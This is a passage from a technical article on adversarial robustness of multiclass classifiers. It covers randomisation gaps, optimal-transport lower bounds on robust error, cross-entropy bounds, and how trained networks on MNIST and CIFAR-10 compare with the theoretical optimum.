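With two classes, the same program always has a best solution in which every q is 0 or 1. The proof is the single-threshold argument used for strategic agents. We draw a number r between 0 and 1, and answer A wherever the randomised classifier gives A a probability of at least r, and B everywhere else. The resulting classifier is safe on each example with probability q, so for at least one r it is as accurate as the randomised classifier.

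In the triangle, each q is 1/2, so a similar conversion would have to produce classifiers that are safe on 1.5 examples on average, but no deterministic classifier is safe on more than one.

Finding the best deterministic classifier means finding the most probable set of examples in which no two conflict, which is NP-hard in general for three or more classes. Finding the best randomised classifier is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly if there aren't too many hyperedges.

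A simple way to find a conflict-free set is to put the examples in random order and keep each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with. An example with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1). *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* uses a weighted version of this argument, the Caro–Wei bound, to put an upper bound on the best deterministic classifier's error.

The linear program also implies that randomising can at most halve the optimal robust error. Two examples with q above 1/2 can't conflict, so a deterministic classifier can be safe on all such examples at once. It may fail on all the others, but the randomised classifier already fails on those at least half the time.

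### Which datasets reward randomising

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, call the difference between the best randomised and best deterministic accuracies under attack the randomisation gap. In one of their examples, five equally likely examples from five classes form a ring, and an attacker can move two of them to the same point only if they are neighbours. A deterministic classifier can be safe on at most two of the five, for an accuracy of 40%. A randomised one can reach 50%, a gap of 10 percentage points. A ring of four or six has no gap, because a deterministic classifier can also reach 50% by being safe on every second example.

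They prove that, for a given set of examples, some choice of probabilities produces a gap exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some group of examples conflict in pairs but can't all become the same input, as in the triangle with ε = 0.55.
- The conflict graph contains a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of examples with no conflicts across the ring, or the reverse pattern, in which each example in such a ring conflicts with all the others except its two neighbours.

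A graph with none of the patterns in the second condition is a perfect graph. Two-class conflict graphs are always perfect, and their cliques (groups in which every pair conflicts) have at most two members, so neither condition can hold for them.

If the adversary can change every feature independently by up to ε, the first condition never holds, though odd rings are still possible. Each example can then take any value in some interval on each feature. If every two intervals in a group overlap, they all share a point, so if every two examples in a group conflict, the adversary can turn them all into the same input.

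For a particular dataset with known probabilities, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, as the triangle with one very common example shows. A computer can check the conditions in polynomial time, but deciding whether the gap is at least a given size is co-NP-complete. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conjecture that no fast test identifies exactly the datasets that have a gap.

The gap between the best deterministic and the best randomised classifier can be large. Suppose ten classes have one example each, all equally likely and equally far apart, and the adversary can move any two examples to the same point, but never three. The best deterministic classifier is right 10% of the time and the best randomised one 50%. With more classes, the gap approaches 50 percentage points, the most that the halving argument allows. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also construct datasets with many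 examples per class whose gap comes arbitrarily close to this limit. In these datasets, no three examples all conflict with one another, so q = 1/2 is possible for every example, but every conflict-free set contains only a small share of the data.

### From matching to grouping

For two classes and infinitely many inputs, Bhagoji and colleagues replaced the cut with optimal transport, which matches examples of one class with examples of the other. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) extends this to K classes.

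They begin with the adversary, who moves the distribution μᵢ of each class i to a new distribution μ̃ᵢ. The best reply is to answer with the most common class at each input. To measure the accuracy of this reply, let λ be the smallest distribution of mass that is everywhere at least as large as each μ̃ᵢ. At every input, λ equals the mass of the most common class, so its total mass is the accuracy. The adversary therefore minimises

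total mass of λ + Σ cost of moving μᵢ to μ̃ᵢ.

If the adversary can make each change either without penalty or not at all, the optimal robust error is 1 minus this minimum. García Trillos and colleagues call the minimisation a generalised barycenter problem, after the ordinary barycenter problem of finding a kind of average of several distributions.

The adversary's plan can also be described as a set of groups. Each group contains at most one example from each class, and the adversary moves its members to the same input, where the classifier can be right about only one of them. A group therefore adds its mass to the accuracy however many members it has, so the adversary tries to cover all the data with as little total group mass as possible. In the triangle with ε = 0.55, the plan is three pairs with a mass of 1/6 each. With ε = 0.6, it is a single group of three with a mass of 1/3.

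Using the largest possible groups isn't always best for the adversary. Suppose u, v and w can all meet, and each can also meet a different further example that conflicts with nothing else. All six examples are equally likely. Grouping u, v and w leaves the other three alone, which makes four groups and an accuracy of 4/6. Pairing each of u, v and w with its further example makes three groups and reduces the accuracy to 3/6.

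Multimarginal optimal transport matches several distributions at once. The standard version groups one point from every distribution, so García Trillos and colleagues add a dummy point to stand in for any class missing from a group. For finite data where each change is either allowed or forbidden, this transport problem is the adversary's linear program on the conflict hypergraph. The transport problem also covers continuous data and penalties that grow with distance. Solving it gives the best attack, and solving its dual gives the best randomised classifier.

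### The cost of finding the groups

Ten classes with 100 examples each have more than 10²⁰ possible groups. According to the 2022 paper, standard algorithms for multimarginal transport may become too slow with more than four classes.

*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of groups in two ways. It lists only groups whose members can meet, and builds larger groups from smaller ones because a group can meet only if every smaller group within it can. It also leaves out groups with more than L members. Every remaining plan is a possible attack, so the result is a lower bound on the robust error.

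A linear program then solves the problem exactly, while Sinkhorn's algorithm solves it approximately. Sinkhorn's algorithm adds a term that favours spreading the plan over many groups, so the solution can be found by repeatedly rescaling the plan until it fits the data. The result approaches the exact solution as the added term shrinks.

If m_k is the mass of groups with k members in the best full plan, leaving out the larger groups lowers the bound by at most

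Σ (k/L − 1) m_k, summed over k > L.

In the triangle with ε = 0.6, the full plan has a mass of 1/3 in one group of three. Allowing only pairs can therefore lower the bound by at most (3/2 − 1) × 1/3 = 1/6. The bound falls by exactly this much, from 2/3 to 1/2.

Considering only small groups of examples gives a lower bound on the optimal error, and this bound is looser when many classes overlap in the same place. If the adversary can move ten equally likely examples from different classes to the same point, the optimal error is 90%, but the bound is only 50% using pairs and 75% using groups of up to four. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* interprets the bound from groups of up to four as the optimal error in a game where the adversary must also give the classifier a hint, a list of four classes that includes the right one.

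Penka (2024), in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification*, avoids a size limit. The linear program has one constraint for each example, so some best plan uses no more groups than there are examples, however many classes there are. The algorithm searches for these few groups as follows:

1. Start with every example in a group of its own.
2. Solve the linear program for the groups found so far.
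3. Pick groups that the solution uses, and change them by adding an example from another class, exchanging one example for another, or removing one.
4. Keep the new groups whose members can all meet, and repeat from step 2.

The bound never gets worse, and it is valid whenever the search stops. But the search can stop before it finds the best plan, and progress slows as useful new groups become rare. Penka tried it on artificial data with ten heavily overlapping classes and on 30 classes of images, where limiting group size would greatly underestimate the error.

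All these methods calculate the optimal error for a sample. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) study how much the result varies from one sample to another. They prove central limit theorems, which show that this variation is approximately normal for large samples. Their first theorem centres the distribution on the average result for samples of the given size, so it doesn't correct a bias such as the one caused by missed conflicts in data with many features. A second theorem centres it on the true value, but for a smoothed version of the problem. The theorems require the dual problem to have a unique solution, which Kim and Kwon prove only for two classes, under further conditions.

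They also show that, with all-or-nothing changes, the optimal robust error can be sensitive to tiny shifts in the data. In their example, three equally likely classes can just meet at one point, and the optimal robust error is 2/3. Moving one example away by any distance, however small, separates it from the other two, which can still meet, and the error drops to 1/3.

### Other loss functions

As with two classes, this approach also gives the lowest cross-entropy loss under attack. This loss is −log q, where q is the probability the classifier gives to the right class. For finite data, switching to any other loss that depends only on q and falls as q rises changes the objective but not the hyperedge constraints.

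Suppose the examples in the triangle have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and ε is 0.55. Always answering with the first class gives the lowest error, 0.4, but its cross-entropy loss is infinite. The lowest cross-entropy loss under attack is 0.673, reached when q is 0.6 for the first example and 0.4 for each of the others. Since −log q is never less than 1 − q, the lowest error of 0.4 is a weak lower bound on this loss.

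*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the transport formulation to convex losses, including cross-entropy and the quadratic loss. For finite data, the learner's problem is a convex program with finitely many variables. Leaving out large groups still gives a valid lower bound.

If the loss depends only on the probability of the right class, λ no longer has to be at least as large as every μ̃ᵢ in the adversary's problem. A penalty on the ratio between μ̃ᵢ and λ replaces this requirement. For cross-entropy, the penalty is a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

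They also give a formula for the best classifier under cross-entropy. If each change is either free or impossible, the formula scores each class by the highest q among that class's examples that can become the input, then divides the scores by their sum. In the triangle, the scores where the first two examples meet are 0.6 and 0.4, which already add up to 1. Where the second and third meet, both scores are 0.4, so each class gets a probability of 1/2.

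If the loss is a convex function of the predicted probabilities, drawing one of several classifiers at random has no advantage. At every input, a single classifier that outputs the average of their probabilities has a loss no higher than the average loss of the random draw.

### Do randomised classifiers help?

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues modelled attacks and defences as a zero-sum game in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). They proved that this game has no Nash equilibrium if both players are deterministic, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better. In their experiments on ten classes of small photographs, randomised networks were right 55% of the time under a strong attack, compared with 42% for networks trained on attacked images in the usual way. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial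 examples* (2021) added robustness guarantees for a general class of randomised classifiers, including neural networks.

The results for two classes seem to contradict this. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) addressed the conflicting findings in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They showed that with two classes, randomising can't improve on the best deterministic classifier if the learner has a wide enough choice of classifiers. The argument with a single threshold r shows why.

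Randomising can still help a learner that has a limited choice of classifiers. Suppose it has only two, and the adversary can fool either of them on every example but never both with the same input. Each classifier alone is always wrong under attack, while choosing between them at random is right half the time. If the two classes, A and B, are equally common, a third classifier that answers A whenever either of the two does is also right at least half the time, because it is right on every A example. But a learner restricted to the original two can't use it. Real networks also offer a limited choice of classifiers, so an improvement from randomising in experiments doesn't contradict the theorem.

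Randomising can also help with two classes if the adversary incurs a penalty for changing an example. Suppose the adversary can change one example of class A and one of class B into the same input z. It gains 1 from an error and loses 0.6 for each change. A deterministic classifier has to assign z to one class, so the adversary changes the other class's example into z, and half the answers are wrong. If the classifier instead answers A or B at z with equal probability, a change gains the adversary only 0.5 on average, which is less than the penalty. The adversary therefore leaves both examples alone, and the classifier makes no errors. The two-class theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every change either has no penalty or is impossible.

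Both sides require the adversary to choose its input before the learner draws a deterministic classifier. If the adversary could see which one was drawn, it would attack that one, and the randomised classifier's accuracy would be an average of deterministic accuracies under attack, which can't exceed the best of them. In the triangle with ε = 0.55, it would fall from 1/2 to at most 1/3.

In practice, secrecy depends on how often the learner draws a classifier. If it draws one and keeps it, an attacker can study that classifier with test inputs, as Lowd and Meek's spammers did. If it draws a new one for every input, a spammer can send the same message again. When each copy has an independent 50% chance of getting through, at least one of five copies gets through about 97% of the time.

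## How trained networks compare with the best possible classifier

The optimal robust error depends only on the data and on the changes the adversary can make, so any neural network trained on the same data can be compared with it. The best possible classifier would have this minimum error under attack, so better training can't help much if a network's error is already close to it.

### Two classes of small images

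In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues compared trained networks with the best possible classifier on three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7 from each collection. In MNIST, these classes are the digits 3 and 7.

They measured most changes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel's brightness. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a budget of 3.8 lets the adversary turn 14 black pixels white, or change every pixel by about 0.14. Two images of different classes conflict if they are at most twice the budget apart.

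The networks came from adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images to cause errors and the network learns from the altered images. They classified 99.9% of unaltered images correctly for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 97% for CIFAR-10. Under attack, their error rate was above the minimum possible, and the gap grew with the attack's budget. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, because a stronger attack might fool the networks more often.

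The gap between trained networks and the best possible classifier was especially large for CIFAR-10, even though its two classes are further apart than those of the other datasets. The adversary needs a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the others to reduce the best classifier to guessing.

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a limit on the change to each pixel. The optimal robust error was 0 at almost every limit they tested. At a limit of 0.5 it rose to 50%, because the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

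### The loss that networks minimise

A network's error changes in jumps as its weights change, so training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss instead. Part of the gap could therefore come from minimising the loss rather than the error. To test this, in 2021 Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest possible cross-entropy loss under attack on the same three collections.

Their algorithm starts with the guess that the classifier should give the right answer with the same probability on every example of a class, equal to that class's share of the data. A linear program either confirms the guess or splits the examples into two groups, and the algorithm repeats the process in each group. In the earlier example with four examples on a line, the first guess is 0.55 for class A and 0.45 for class B. The linear program splits the examples into one group at 0 and 1 and another at 2 and 3.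 The shares of classes A and B are 7/8 and 1/8 in the first group and 1/3 and 2/3 in the second, and these are the best values. On the image collections, the algorithm takes tens of seconds.

The lowest possible cross-entropy loss on the line is 0.533, and the lowest possible error is 0.25. A network with a loss of 0.6 is therefore close to the best possible loss, though it would look poor if its loss were compared with the lowest error.

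On the images, the networks came closer to the lowest possible loss than to the lowest possible error. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that the choice of loss explains only part of the gap in error. The network's architecture affected how close training came to the minimum, while the activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, hardly mattered. At some budgets, training the network towards the optimal probabilities instead of complete certainty also helped.

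With two classes, a classifier that minimized cross-entropy loss would also minimize error if it always chose the likelier class. The adversary's best strategy against this loss mixes conflicting examples in the same proportions as the classifier's probabilities, so choosing the likelier class makes as few errors as possible against that strategy. On the line, this choice is right at 0 and 3, which gives the minimum error of 0.25. The choice of loss can therefore matter only because networks fall short of the minimum. Near the boundary, even a small shortfall can cause an error. Lowering the probability of the right class from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the loss by only 0.04 but makes the answer wrong.

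García Trillos and García Trillos calculated cross-entropy bounds for more than two classes in 2025, and in their experiments these were tighter than bounds based on the error. They also covered a family of losses between the two,

(1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α),

where q is the probability of the right class. The loss is 1 − q when α is 0, and it approaches −log q as α approaches 1. The best classifier may rule out a class completely if α is below 1, but not if α is 1 or more.

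### Three and ten classes

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (2023) reports that the gap between trained networks and the optimal classifier is larger with more classes. One test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each of planes, birds and ships. At a budget where the optimal robust error is close to 0, adversarial training did not bring a network's error much below 60%, compared with 67% for random guessing. Larger networks did slightly better at small budgets and no better at large ones.

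The calculation used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, with all ten classes. At small budgets, considering groups of three or four conflicting images barely changed the bound obtained from pairs. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 3, about 3 million conflicting groups of three and 10 million of four had no effect on the bound. At small budgets, the upper bound for deterministic classifiers was also close to the lower bound, so randomising could gain little.

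The next table compares the optimal robust error with the errors of the best certified networks on a 2023 leaderboard. A certified network comes with a method that can prove, for some images, that no allowed change will alter the network's answer. The network's error counts every image for which the answer is wrong or this proof fails.

| Images | Budget | Optimal robust error | Certified network's error |
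|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so a budget of 1 lets the adversary change each by only about 0.018. Certified errors can overstate a network's weakness, because a proof may fail even if no attack would succeed. But the ten-class networks tested with actual attacks were also far from the optimum, even at small budgets.

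The optimal errors in the table depend only on the images and the budget, so they still apply to newer networks. The network errors are from 2023 or earlier, and better training may have reduced them since.

### Why the game does not force these errors

If the optimal robust error is 0, no two images of different classes are within twice the budget of each other. A classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest training image then labels every training image correctly, even after any alteration within the budget, because the altered image is still closer to its original than to any image of another class.

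The adversarially trained networks made these errors on their own training images, so a shortage of examples can't explain them. Either no weights would let a network of that kind withstand the attacks, or training fails to find them. Larger networks did only slightly better in the three-class test, which is some evidence for the second explanation, but the 2021 tests found that architecture mattered. Neither study separates the two causes.

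For certified networks, the size of the training set is a third possible cause. Leaderboards normally report errors on new images, while the optimal errors in the table are for training images. A network could therefore do worse than the table's optimum simply because it was trained on too few examples.

### What a sample shows about new images

The full distribution of images may also contain conflicts that the sample misses. Let R(f) be the robust error of a classifier f on the full distribution, and Rₙ(f) its robust error on a sample of n examples. On average over samples,

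E[min Rₙ(f)] ≤ min R(f),

where each minimum is over all classifiers. The classifier that is best for the full distribution has the same error on samples, on average, as on the full distribution, and a classifier chosen to suit a particular sample can only do better on that sample. A sample therefore gives too low an estimate on average, or at best the right one.

The optimal robust error on a sample can be far lower than on the distribution it came from. Suppose two classes have the same distribution, in which each image has 784 pixels with independent brightnesses drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every classifier is wrong half the time, even without an adversary. But two such images are typically about 11.4 apart, so a sample of 2,000 images from each class would almost certainly contain no conflicts at a budget of 4. Its optimal robust error would then be 0 instead of 50%.

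Networks can tell unaltered real digits apart almost perfectly, so real digits are unlike this example. Still, the example shows that an estimate of 0 can't rule out conflicts among new images. The conclusion about training images doesn't depend on such an estimate, because their optimal error is exact.

#### Limit theorems

Kim and Kwon describe how the estimate varies between samples. If R̂ₙ is the optimal robust error of a sample of size n, their first theorem states that, for large n,

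√n (R̂ₙ − E[R̂ₙ]) is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance σ².

σ² is the variance of a score g(x) for a randomly drawn example. This score lies between 0 and 1, and its average is 1 minus the optimal robust error R, so σ² is at most R(1 − R). With R = 10% and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most about 0.3 percentage points. Estimates from different samples would agree closely, but they could all be too low.

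The second theorem, for inputs with added random noise, has the same form, but with the optimal robust error of the noisy distribution in place of E[R̂ₙ].

Neither theorem covers a strict budget. Kim and Kwon instead assume that the adversary's penalty grows smoothly with distance, for example as (distance/ε)ᵖ with p above 1. As p increases, this penalty approaches a strict budget of ε. They justify the assumption with their three-class example, in which a tiny shift halves the optimal error. The same problem can occur with two classes. Two equally common examples exactly 2ε apart have an optimal robust error of 50%, which drops to 0 if they are slightly further apart.

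Kim and Kwon also bound the error of a classifier that is optimal for a sample of n examples. With d features and d at least 3, its robust error on the full distribution exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times n^(−1/d) on average. Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many with ten features. If the data vary in fewer dimensions than they have features, the lower number largely determines the rate. With 20 such dimensions, halving the bound would still take about a million times as many examples. The bound is for the worst case, so a particular dataset may need fewer.

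### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

In the earlier example with one strong feature and 16 weak ones, the most robust classifier had a higher ordinary error because it ignored the weak features. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study how far the best boundary moves when the adversary can shift inputs by up to ε. They consider two classes and allow the learner any classifier. The distance between the best robust boundary and the best ordinary one, within any bounded region, is at most

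- C√ε if the ordinary boundary may have corners,
- Cε if it is smooth.

The constant C depends on the distribution. The theorem requires the difference between the two class densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). Ignoring constants, with ten features and ε = 0.01, the earlier bound is 0.68 and the new bounds are 0.1 and 0.01.

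Moving the boundary slightly reduces ordinary accuracy very little, because the two classes are almost equally likely for the inputs it passes over. If the boundary moves by δ, the ordinary error rises by at most an amount proportional to δ². In the earlier disc example, shifts of up to 0.05 reduce the best circle's radius from 0.5 to 0.44, but the ordinary error rises only from 25% to 25.4%.

Morris and colleagues extend the theorem to samples, but the number of examples required grows as a power of 1/ε, with an exponent between 1.5d and 3d, where d is the number of features. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10¹⁵ examples. The sample version also assumes that both classes can occur anywhere in the region, which doesn't fit clearly written digits.

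#### The best possible learning rate

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, combine the cost of learning from a sample with the cost of the attack. They measure a classifier's excess error, which is its error under attack minus the lowest possible error without an attack. This is at most the sum of two quantities, and at least half that sum:

- the classifier's ordinary error minus the lowest possible ordinary error,
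- the probability that a random input is close enough to the boundary for an attack to change the answer.

The best achievable excess error depends on how smoothly the class probabilities vary and how often they are close to 1/2. Suppose moving an input by a small distance t changes the probability of a class by at most about t^β, with β no greater than 1, and the share of inputs whose probability is within t of 1/2 is at most about t^α. If αβ is below 1, the best guarantee for n examples, d features and shifts of up to r is, leaving out constants,

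n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term shrinks as the sample grows, but the second remains even if the distribution is known exactly. If smoothness varies between features, the first term depends on the harmonic mean of the β values and the second on the smallest β. Extra smoothness in the other features therefore speeds up learning but doesn't reduce the order of the second term, which comes from the attack.

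The second term comes from narrow strips where the best ordinary answer differs from the answer on both sides. Suppose a strip has width h, and the class probability inside it differs from 1/2 by about h^β. If the classifier ignores the strip, its ordinary error rises by about h^(β+1). If it gives the strip its own answer, the adversary can push inputs across the strip's edges, which adds about r to the error under attack. The two increases are equal when h is about r^(1/(β+1)). A distribution can have about h^(αβ−1) such strips, and multiplying that by r gives the second term.

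The learner may therefore have to give up some ordinary accuracy to withstand attacks. Take one feature with β = 1 and α = 1/2, and shifts of up to 0.001. With enough examples, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives these orders of magnitude:

| Ordinary error allowed above the minimum | Best guarantee for excess error under attack |
|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.0056 or more | 0.0056 |

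With a million examples, the best guarantee for ordinary excess error is about 0.001. A learner who insists on this guarantee accepts an excess error under attack of about 0.010, nearly twice what would otherwise be possible.

This is consistent with the small loss in the disc example. Morris and colleagues keep the distribution fixed as the shifts shrink, so the shifts eventually become much smaller than the width of any strip. Zhang and colleagues consider the worst distribution for each size of shift, and that distribution can always contain strips of the critical width.

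Zhang and colleagues also built a classifier that achieves the best rate under most of their conditions without knowing how smooth the probabilities are. It fits simple curves to the data in small regions and sets their size by measuring its error under attack on held-out examples. When β is 1 and r is 0.01, the regions should be at least about 0.1 wide, ten times the size of the shifts.

They compared it with other methods on 569 breast tumours, using three measurements of each, scaled from 0 to 1. Averaged over 17 attack sizes from 0 to 0.08, the new classifier had an error of 6.4% on unseen cases. With only three features, two adversarially trained networks were almost as good, with errors of 6.8% and 7.0%. Two nearest-neighbour methods designed to resist attacks had errors of 8.9% and 9.6%.
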